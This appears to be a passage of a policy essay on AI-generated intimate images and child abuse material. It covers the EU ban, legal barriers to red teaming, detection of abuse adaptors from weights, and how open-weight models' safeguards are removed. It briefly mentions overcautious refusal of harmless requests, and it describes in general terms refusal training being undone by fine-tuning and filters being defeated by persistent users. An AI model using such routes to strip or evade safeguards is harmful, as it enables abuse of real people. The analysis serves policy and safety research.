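A hypothetical app called UndressMe advertises that it can remove the clothes from any photograph. Its purpose is plain, so the first condition applies, and the provider can't defend itself by adding a keyword filter. It might escape the ban only by ensuring that every adult depicted had consented. For systems intended to make intimate images, Recital 12 calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A checkbox would record only the user's claim that the person had agreed. A reliable check might require the person in the photograph to verify their identity and approve the edit, and the app would then lose most of its business.

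PictureHelp, a general image service, refuses sexualising edits of uploaded photographs, checks its output and suspends users who keep trying. Before release, its testers made thousands of attempts to get past the safeguards and fixed the weaknesses they found. One user spends two days on an elaborate series of requests and gets a nude picture of a colleague. PictureHelp probably hasn't broken the ban, because its safeguards were sound and the result is hard to reproduce. The user is responsible for the picture, under criminal law or the Act's rule for deployers.

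If the user publishes the method and hundreds of people copy it, the misuse becomes foreseeable, reproducible and known to PictureHelp, which then has to correct it. The law sets no deadline, but a company that fixed the weakness within days would be in a far stronger position than one that waited for its next model.

Suppose that another company, PictureFree, offers the same model without the filters. A user can upload a photograph and get a nude version on the first attempt. PictureFree never advertised this, and most of its customers make greeting cards, but the second condition still applies. PictureFree may not offer the system in the EU until it adds adequate safeguards. Customers who use it to make greeting cards do nothing wrong.

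PictureHelp and PictureFree use the same model, but only PictureFree is illegal. The ban therefore addresses AI systems, meaning complete products, and not models as such. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued about misuse in general, a model's safety depends heavily on how people can use it. Recital 12 accordingly says the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. Köver adds that, for a general chatbot, the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the forbidden content, so a company could comply by switching off image editing and keeping the rest of the chatbot online.

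### Users, deployers and fines

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, however good or bad the system's safeguards are. Someone who defeats PictureHelp's filters to make such material breaks the ban. An advertising agency that uses PictureFree for lawful pictures doesn't, even if the system once produces a nude by accident.

*EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026) states that the ban also applies to private individuals. That is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would more likely fall under national criminal law. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish such images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

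The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the limit for breaches of Article 55. But for small and medium-sized companies, as Jarovsky points out, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so an undressing app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Orders to withdraw products matter more because the companies that break the ban most deliberately may face the smallest fines.

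### Objections to the ban

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new prohibition or should have enforced the rules it had. Her case is strong for Grok, since X already had to assess the risks of its own service. If the Commission can't get results in a case involving CSAM, she argues, it will do worse on disputed harms such as disinformation. But the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, so a small undressing website does not have to write such a risk report. The ban also applies before anyone shares a picture, whereas platform rules mostly concern what happens afterwards.

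Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decision-making, warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by other people. The group said this would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. The law partly addresses this concern by treating someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model as the provider of a new system. Alexandersson, who writes for the Swedish internet-rights group Femte juli, notes that the Act's usual exemption for open source doesn't cover prohibited practices, and that it is unclear how the Act applies to people who distribute only model weights.

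Free-speech advocates can also object that providers may refuse lawful art, sex education or satire, because they risk a penalty of 7% of turnover for blocking too little and none under the ban for blocking too much. The ban has no equivalent of China's limit on refusals. However, Recital 14 describes a closely tailored ban that covers only realistic intimate material of identifiable people, allows material made with consent, and requires general-purpose providers to take reasonable measures. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside it.

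That reply is convincing for most art but less so for political satire. A realistic nude of a president riding a dragon would still be illegal without the president's consent, because realism is judged by the person's face, voice or body, not the scene. Few satirists need a photorealistic nude to make their point, so the loss to satire seems small next to the harm to victims. The blocking of lawful images is a greater concern. The final guidelines could reduce it by recommending that providers measure how often this happens as well as how often they fail to block illegal images.

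European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups, campaigned against the wider omnibus package as a rollback of digital rights from the start, before lawmakers added the ban. The same law that banned undressing apps also postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so someone can reasonably support the ban and still dislike the rest of the law. The Parliament says the package makes compliance easier while keeping the Act's main provisions.

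Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) think the ban is too narrow. For *Targeted and Ignored*, they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an undressing tool next to a politician's portrait or biography. A gateway site may not run an AI system, so Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover these sites, as well as the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility.

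### Enforcing the ban

National authorities will handle most cases. Germany's is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI Act work, according to a Tagesspiegel report that Köver cites. The AI Office is responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for systems inside very large platforms. Grok on X meets both descriptions, so the AI Office would handle any future case about it under the ban. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

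An AI Act case about Grok could be difficult to run. For AI systems inside very large platforms, the starting point under Recital 32 is the platform's DSA risk assessment, but X left Grok out of its assessments. The Commission can also use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. The AI Office can still investigate on its own, though it may have to ask for the same documents twice.

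The ban is hard to enforce against small undressing sites. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Many operators are hard to find or work from outside the EU, and a blocked site can return under a new name. So on the first day of the ban, the Commission also put pressure on the services that bring these sites customers, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading.

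The sites' main safeguard seems to be a box or pop-up where users confirm that they have consent. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test strongly suggests that the sites have no serious filters, but it can't prove a breach of the rule on intimate images, because the picture didn't show a real person whose consent was needed.

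Regulators who want better proof need either full access to how a site processes uploaded pictures or a legal way to test it with photographs of real people. Mantzarlis suggests a protected testing scheme that uses images donated by volunteers. This could work for adults, who can consent to the test.

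## Testing for child abuse material where producing it is a crime

Under the EU ban, providers are expected to show that their safeguards against CSAM work. The direct test is to ask the model for such images in every way a tester can think of and see whether any appear. In many countries that is a crime whatever the purpose. Developers therefore rely on indirect tests, which all leave gaps. Outsiders can check very little of what developers report. The United Kingdom has passed a law that could let authorised bodies run the direct test. In the United States, developers were still asking for similar protection in 2026.

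### The risk to testers in the United States

Federal law prohibits making, possessing or distributing CSAM. It covers computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of real children, altered pictures of identifiable children, and any obscene image of a child. Some images of wholly invented children may fall outside the law, because the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban in 2002. Testers can't safely rely on that gap, since they can't know in advance exactly what a model will produce.

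Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, write that even an attempt to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, regardless of intent or success. On that reading, a red team could commit a crime even if the filter it was testing blocked every attempt. Federal law offers a defence to a possession charge if someone held fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but a serious test involves thousands of attempts.

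Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, has made the best-known case for changing this. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports her view that companies may want safer models but face legal risk if they test them properly, while offenders aren't held back by that risk. Prosecutors would have little to gain from charging an honest tester, but a company's lawyers can't promise staff that they won't be charged, and a conviction could mean years in prison.

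Pfefferkorn would prefer a narrow federal law that protects red teaming for CSAM. Without one, the Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A later administration could withdraw such a letter at any time, as it could an executive order. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but she doubts that this would work for a whole industry.

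State laws can't remove the legal risk to testers. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but a tester there could still face federal charges. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (April 2026), a set of policy proposals, still asked federal policymakers for clear protection for good-faith tests with images. *Position* (July 2026), a paper on open problems in preventing AI-made CSAM, still described prompting a model for such material as a violation of US law.

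OpenAI also wants states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a crime even if the model refuses. That would help prosecutors pursue offenders who keep probing a filter. But if a state adopted this proposal without the accompanying protection for testers, testers would face more legal risk than before.

The Grok scandal gave Pfefferkorn's argument more attention. According to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page, she urged Congress in a January 2026 New York Times article to hold hearings on a legal safe harbour. But legal risk explains little of what went wrong with Grok. xAI could lawfully have tested whether its editor would undress consenting adults, as the Reuters reporters did with their own photographs. A filter that blocked those edits would also have stopped many of the worst images of children.

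### The British testing defence

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the Home Secretary create a defence for people authorised to test technology. They may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or test whether a tool can be used to create such material. Testing what a tool can be used to create covers ordinary red teaming of a general-purpose model.

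The defence can apply to many offences, from making indecent images of children to creating intimate images of adults without their consent. An earlier version of the bill covered only CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, Hanson (2025) explains that the government widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images and other forms of child abuse, such as advice on grooming. Testers could therefore examine chatbots as well as image generators.

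The Act doesn't say who will qualify to test. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) expected the testers to come from technology companies and child protection charities. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) refers to organisations with a legitimate need to test and says civil servants could also do it. Parliament won't vote on individual authorisations, because the government wants to be able to change them quickly.

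Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaching them an offence punishable by a fine, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can also charge fees to recover their costs. The memorandum says the conditions will probably be mostly technical but doesn't list them. The important details are still missing, such as how testers must store an image, who may look at it and when they must delete it.

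Ministers have had the power to create the defence since 29 June 2026. Before it protects anyone, they must make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorise particular testers. Until they have done both, British developers are in much the same position as American ones.

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not taken effect by August 2026. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says it targets people who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers. Researchers studying such models would still need to possess them, so the testing defence can cover this offence too.

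### What indirect tests miss

Developers can start by checking the training data. Software computes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each picture and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. This check is lawful and inexpensive, and it lets developers remove material that no model should learn from. However, it can't detect new images, and a model trained on clean data may still be unsafe.

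A model can combine things it has learnt separately, so one trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and her colleagues tested this with a harmless combination. They automatically removed about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data, and the resulting model could still produce a child wearing glasses, Mithani reports. The result was preliminary, but it suggests that removing most of the pictures in a category isn't enough to prevent such combinations.

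Because of this, Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, suggests testing separately whether a model can draw a child and whether it can draw a naked adult. If it can do both, testers should assume that it can produce CSAM. Both tests are generally legal, and the assumption is cautious. But the result is the same for nearly every image model that allows adult content. Developers also can't use it to learn whether a new filter has halved the risk or done nothing, because the filter is meant to block the combination, which the tests never try.

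Developers can test more realistically with text alone, by sending forbidden requests to the request classifier with the image generator disconnected and counting how many it flags. No image can result, even when testers try other languages, euphemisms and fictional framings. OpenAI asks for protection specifically for image-based red teaming, which suggests that its lawyers worry less about text. Local law still matters, since possessing written advice on abusing children is an offence in Britain.

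Such a test shows how well the first filter works but not what happens when a request gets past it. An innocent-looking request combined with an uploaded photograph may produce an illegal image, and the developer needs to know whether the classifier that checks finished images would catch it. Organisations authorised to hold known CSAM can run that classifier on their collections, but new AI-made images may look different.

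Developers sometimes search for memorised training data by prompting a language model until it reproduces some. *Position* rules this out for CSAM because success would mean producing the illegal image.

### An audit that produces no image

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, looked for a test that examines the inside of a model instead. They studied LoRA adaptors, small files that change how an image model behaves, for example by making every picture look like a watercolour. Hobbyists make them cheaply and share them on sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face. Offenders also make adaptors for generating CSAM, including some designed to depict particular children.

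Most image generators of this kind start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The new method, called Gaussian probing, uses the noise but never makes the picture:

1. The auditor attaches the adaptor to its base model and feeds in random noise, without a prompt.
2. At each step, software records the activations in chosen layers of the model.
3. The software averages these over all the steps and many noise samples.
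4. A classifier compares the result with those of adaptors whose purpose is already known.

For each layer, the average is:

Φ = (1/mT) · Σ H(t, j)

H(t, j) stands for the activations at step t for noise sample j, and the sum runs over all T steps and m samples. If an adaptor has pushed the model towards a certain kind of picture, the average should shift in a recognisable direction. The team chose random noise partly because searching for the inputs that best reveal CSAM adaptors might have led to inputs that would generate CSAM, and a court might have seen that as intent.

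A simpler method would feed the adaptor's raw numbers to a classifier. In a test with harmless and adult adaptors from CivitAI, this worked about as well as Gaussian probing at first, but it seems to have relied partly on how adult adaptors tended to make larger changes to the model. An uploader could disguise that by rescaling the numbers. When the researchers did so, the chance that the simpler method would rank a random adult adaptor above a random harmless one fell from 92% to 83%, while the chance for Gaussian probing rose from 92% to 94%.

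The team then tested the classifier on adaptors specialised for CSAM, and it caught all of them. The team accessed these adaptors through authorised organisations, without possessing them or handling any abuse images.

| Base model | CSAM adaptors tested | Caught | Miss rate the result can't rule out | Harmless adaptors wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | About 15% | Under 1% |
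| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | About 8% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | About 4% | 4.21% |

The fourth column is a standard calculation from the sample sizes. A method that missed 15% of such adaptors would still have about a 5% chance of catching 18 out of 18. The team had good reason to keep the origin of the adaptors secret, but this means outsiders can't tell whether several had the same maker, which would have made the test easier.

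When the team announced the method in July 2026, WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* gave its accuracy as 100 percent. That figure is the share of CSAM adaptors the method caught, and it doesn't account for false alarms. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adaptors a month and 100 of them are specialised for CSAM. If the method catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one flag in 11 will be correct. At the 4.21% false alarm rate for FLUX, about one in 43 will be. That rate may fall with more noise samples, since the team used only four for FLUX, compared with 512 for the other models.

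Reviewing those flags would be unusually hard because nobody may lawfully run a flagged adaptor to check it, whereas a reviewer can read a flagged conversation about weapons. Reviewers would have to look at the adaptor's description, sample pictures and uploader, or send the adaptor to an authorised body. Once the British offence takes effect, a host that learns it is hosting a CSAM generator will be safe from prosecution only if it promptly removes it, so many hosts may remove everything the method flags.

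Gaussian probing is an advance for platforms, which previously had to wait for someone to report a harmful adaptor. It is much less useful to the developer of a general-purpose model. The team tested only whether someone had trained an adaptor directly on a type of material, and it doesn't yet know whether the method would work on a complete model. The method also can't detect an ability that appears only when a user combines several adaptors, and it doesn't test whether a hosted model's filters work.

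*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), work by other researchers with support from the UK AI Security Institute, also looks for CSAM adaptors in a model's parameters. In November, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) still listed detection without generating output as an open problem. It noted that a reliable method could also give investigators evidence that someone had built a model for abuse.

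### What developers say they do

In 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit network for people who work on responsible technology, drew up principles called Safety by Design. Companies including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and CivitAI committed to removing CSAM from their training data, assessing models for child safety before release and keeping their safeguards up to date afterwards. They also committed to red teaming for AI-made CSAM, though the law largely prevents them from doing this in full.

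Few AI developers explain how they test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) when producing it is a crime. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts red-team for child sexual exploitation but gave no details of the method. Thorn offers red teaming to AI companies, but its engineer David Rust-Smith said it would do more if the legal limits were clearer. To test its detection software on real CSAM, Thorn has to wait for results from partners who are legally allowed to hold the material.

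OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) gives one of the fuller public accounts of a developer's safeguards. The company removes CSAM from its training data and trains its models to refuse. It compares uploads with hashes of known material and uses a classifier from Thorn to look for new images. Other classifiers take account of the conversation, and human experts review what they flag. A filter on generated pictures alone wouldn't be enough, because some users upload abuse images and ask for a detailed description, or try to draw the model into sexual role-play about children.

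OpenAI says it bans anyone who tries to upload or generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports, which passes them to the police. If the user came through another company's app, OpenAI first gives that company a chance to ban the person, but OpenAI cuts off apps with persistent problems. It also looks for banned users who return under new accounts.

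A false positive can do much more harm here than in a weapons filter. A parent who uploads a photograph of a child's rash to ask for medical advice could end up in a police file. OpenAI's April 2026 proposals therefore call for a person to review what the software finds before a company reports it. They also call for each report to include the user's prompt, the relevant account details and the likely origin of the image, and for companies to combine reports about the same user. This should save time for investigators, who need to know quickly whether a picture shows a real child in danger.

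The proposals describe sensible safeguards but include no error rates, test results or deadlines. Two state attorneys general, Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, made a similar point in the foreword, writing that any voluntary framework depends on specific commitments and on companies' willingness to be held to them.

### What outsiders can check

Some companies publish how many reports they send to NCMEC. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* covers the first half of 2025 and notes that several reports may concern the same user or the same image. A rise in reports could mean more abuse, better detection or more duplicates. The count also doesn't show how many attempts succeeded unnoticed, which a red team would want to know.

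Independent researchers face the same criminal law as companies, usually with less money for lawyers. They can test whether a service sexualises pictures of consenting adults, and they can check published training data against hash lists if an authorised body helps. When a service posts its output in public, as Grok did, they can also count what appears. But for a private chatbot with an unpublished training set, the public has to rely on the developer's own account for nearly everything. The UK AI Security Institute can spend hours bypassing a company's biology filter and publish how long it took, but nobody publishes a comparable figure for CSAM.

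### Would an exemption shelter abusers?

The most serious objection to a testing exemption is that offenders could use it. Someone caught with thousands of AI-made images could claim to be a safety researcher, and that might be hard to disprove to a jury. Pfefferkorn would protect only people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. OpenAI would exclude negligent and reckless conduct from the exemption.

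Limiting protection to employees and contractors would stop a lone offender from claiming after an arrest that they were testing a model. It wouldn't stop someone who sets up a one-person company, and many undressing apps are very small businesses. It would also exclude academics and charities unless a developer hired them, so companies could choose who checks them. The British approach is better on both points. Testers need permission in advance, so an offender can't invent a testing role afterwards, and the government can authorise an organisation that the developer dislikes. However, small developers may face delays and fees that a large company would hardly notice.

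Other people object that the state shouldn't license anyone to make images of child abuse, even for a good purpose. This objection is strongest when an image might resemble a real child. Testers can avoid naming anyone or uploading anyone's photo, but a model trained on real abuse images could still reproduce a victim's face. Testers may also suffer from what they see, and a poorly guarded store of test images could leak.

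These are good reasons to limit direct tests but not to ban them. If testers miss a weakness, users of a large service could exploit it to make far more images than the tests would have produced, and nobody would delete those. A licence could require testers to use the indirect methods first and try direct generation only for questions they can't answer with those methods. Software could score each image and destroy it at once, so that people rarely had to look at one. An inspector could check logs of every attempt to confirm that the testing was genuine.

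Pfefferkorn has also encountered people in Congress who see legal protection for red teaming as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. But if those companies could test lawfully, regulators could demand the results, and a company that released an unsafe image generator could no longer claim that the law had kept it from finding out.

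## Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up the control over filters, accounts and updates that it would have as the model's host. Users decide whether to run a filter, and they can easily undo refusal training. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data works better, but it doesn't stop users from supplying the material later. The best open models are less than a year behind the best hosted ones, so filters on hosted models mostly just delay attackers who are willing to switch to open models.

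### How the safeguards come off

Filters run separately from the model, so users can leave them off, which can remove most of the protection. In DeepSeek's tests of R1, the filter on the hosted service protected against jailbreaks far more than the model's own refusals did.

Refusal training changes the weights, so it does come with the download. But it mostly affects whether the model answers and leaves what the model knows in place, so a little more fine-tuning can bring the answers back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that attackers can consistently undo existing defences within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

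Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to remove the safeguards themselves. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper estimates that about 7,000 open models have had their safeguards deliberately removed. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most skilled person willing to share the modified model, which is much harder than withstanding the average user.

Users can also remove safeguards by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary encyclopedia text, one of the stronger defences against biological misuse quickly stopped working. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents might never notice such a change.

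The developer can't reverse the release of a model's weights or the removal of its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues point out that platforms such as Hugging Face can delete a harmful model, which stops many casual users, but motivated ones can find other copies. The developer also can't make anyone install a fix. Attackers may even look for weaknesses in hosted models by studying a similar open model, where the developer is less likely to notice them.

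### Stable Diffusion and its training data

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion with public weights in August 2022. The release included a filter that checked generated images, but it ran on the user's computer and the user could turn it off.

The model had learned from part of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned web images that the German non-profit LAION had compiled automatically. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 suspected abuse images through these links. Child protection organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models people had already downloaded.

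The confirmed images were fewer than one in five million, although Thiel couldn't check links that no longer worked. They probably explain little of what Stable Diffusion can do, since a model can combine what it has learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children. Their presence still seriously wronged the children in them, and checking the links against lists of known abuse images would have caught many of the images before training.

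Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5. Runway, the company that had published version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face in 2024, but by then other copies were easy to find. Because users can keep running old copies, the developer of an open-weight model can't move them all to a safer version the way a company that hosts its model can.

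Offenders soon altered Stable Diffusion to make CSAM. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, reported that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal. The offenders used openly available software, mainly Stable Diffusion, and some shared models they had fine-tuned to depict particular victims.

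### The 2026 figures on abuse images

The IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025. If the second half of the year matches the first, the 2026 total will be about 2.8 times that of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

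These figures cover only still images, and the number of videos is also growing, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). A British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves removed received 420 reports of pictures that the children believed were fake or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

The IWF counts what its analysts find and assess, so part of the increase could come from more searching. The count is also probably a small fraction of what exists. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for 11 days of Grok alone was several times higher, though it used a broader definition than the legal one.

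The IWF totals don't show which models made the images. The evidence that offenders use open models comes from other sources, including the 2023 forum study and the 126 CSAM adaptors, all for open image models, on which Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their detector. Offenders have good reason to prefer open models, because nobody checks the output or reports them to the police. But the Grok scandal showed that a hosted model with weak filters can make such images at a scale no forum could match, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to open models.

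### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, its researchers altered the larger of the two models as a capable attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch.

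The team first trained the model until its refusals fell to nearly zero, without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computer systems.

The biology version improved a great deal, partly because it no longer refused. On OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point higher than the company's hosted o3 model on one test and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity version hardly improved, mainly because it managed its time and tools badly. It couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

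According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the release decision depended on whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On the first question, OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the company's own training methods had not brought the model to that threshold. On the second, another open model already scored about as well on most tests.

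This was a much better test than counting how often the released version refuses, which is weak evidence about a model that anyone can retrain. Other developers of open models should copy it. However, the comparison with o3 isn't very reassuring, since o3 had already beaten most virologists on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI had also begun treating a newer hosted product as "High" in biology a month earlier.

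The test may also have underestimated what attackers could do. Wallace and colleagues had small training sets, used fairly simple tools and didn't retrain the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. The result applies to the attack methods of 2025, but the weights will remain available as those methods improve. However, the team didn't retrain the competing open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk those models already posed.

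Wallace and colleagues warn against looking only at this added, or "marginal", risk. If ten releases in a row were each 5% more capable than the best open model before them, no single release would look dangerous, but the tenth would be 63% more capable than the best open model before the first. They also expect that even small open models could eventually reach the "High" threshold.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

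OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biology text, but the halving made no visible difference. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested more thorough filtering. They trained several models from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without text related to biological threats, and compared them.

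Their filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 8% of the main training documents did. The strictest version removed all flagged documents. A gentler version, for the last stage of training, passed the flagged documents to a classifier that kept the harmless ones. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

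The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The team measured their knowledge with exam questions on subjects related to biological weapons, chosen so that the answers are harmless. Always picking the longest answer got 46% right on the original multiple-choice test, so the team removed many questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology.

When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology. The team then attacked the filtered models and, for comparison, models with "circuit breaking", a defence added after training that scrambles how a model processes harmful material.

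| Attack | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biological threat text | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Failed much sooner |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Resisted | Failed quickly |
| Supplying the missing information with the question | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the information | Failed | Failed |

Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against most attacks but not against the combined attack in the last row. The team also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their test scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them how such questions tend to work.

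O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. This would explain why other researchers had less success filtering out toxic text. It also suggests that filtering will be less useful against fraud or harassment, which require little special knowledge.

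The resistance is impressive compared with earlier defences but small in absolute terms. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which almost anyone could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than the chips, since the harmless dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A similar cost would stop many individuals, but once someone published a suitable dataset or a model trained on it, everyone else could use it for almost nothing.

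### What the 2026 studies add

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* challenged the main result. Using the models that O'Brien and colleagues had published, it found a method that needs little compute and makes the unfiltered model resist fine-tuning about as well as the filtered one. The method rearranges the model's weights without removing knowledge. Slow learning during an attack therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing, and the paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

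This is a serious problem for claims about how much fine-tuning a filtered model can withstand, but much less so for the finding that filtered models contain less knowledge to begin with. Someone who downloads such a model and only asks it questions would still get worse answers.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by suppressing unwanted knowledge during training, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. After this training, a one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. The method did less damage to other knowledge as models grew, which is encouraging, but the models tested were small. The October criticism may also apply, since the main evidence is again how slowly a model learns.

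Removing knowledge after training still looks unreliable. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods for making a model forget material related to biological and chemical weapons, and none prevented the model from relearning it.

Specialised biology models raise the same issue. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), data filtering has been their usual safeguard. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, and the developers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. Nobody can tell how much the filtering had achieved, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

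### What developers of open models provide

The main safeguards in gpt-oss are data filtering and refusal training. Many other developers do less. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found large differences in safety practice between developers of open models. The forum essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* criticizes many companies for typically including few significant safeguards.

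Some recent open-weight models refuse a lot. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused nearly all the clearly dangerous biology requests in *RefusalBench* and most of the harmless ones. An honest scientist may get frustrated and switch to an altered copy that refuses nothing, so overcautious refusal training could make unrestricted models more popular.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, has tested both open and hosted models on requests for help with terrorist operations. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that three in five failed. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, reported poor results in an earlier pilot too. It found even worse results for open models that users had altered to stop them refusing, which had almost none of their safeguards left.

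### Whether filters only send attackers elsewhere

If a hosted model refuses a request, an attacker can download an open-weight one. Whether this makes the hosted filter pointless depends on how many attackers switch and how much worse the open model is.

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without AI, 3% with the best open model and 4% with the best hosted model. A perfect filter on the hosted model reduces the chance from 4% to 3% for an attacker who switches to the open model, and to 2% for one who doesn't. If an open model catches up with the hosted one, the filter no longer helps against attackers who switch, but it works as well as before against the rest.

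Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. A closed model's filter therefore delays access to a new ability by less than a year for attackers who switch to an open model, unless the developers of open models manage to withhold that ability. That leaves governments little time to improve the screening of DNA orders or other defences.

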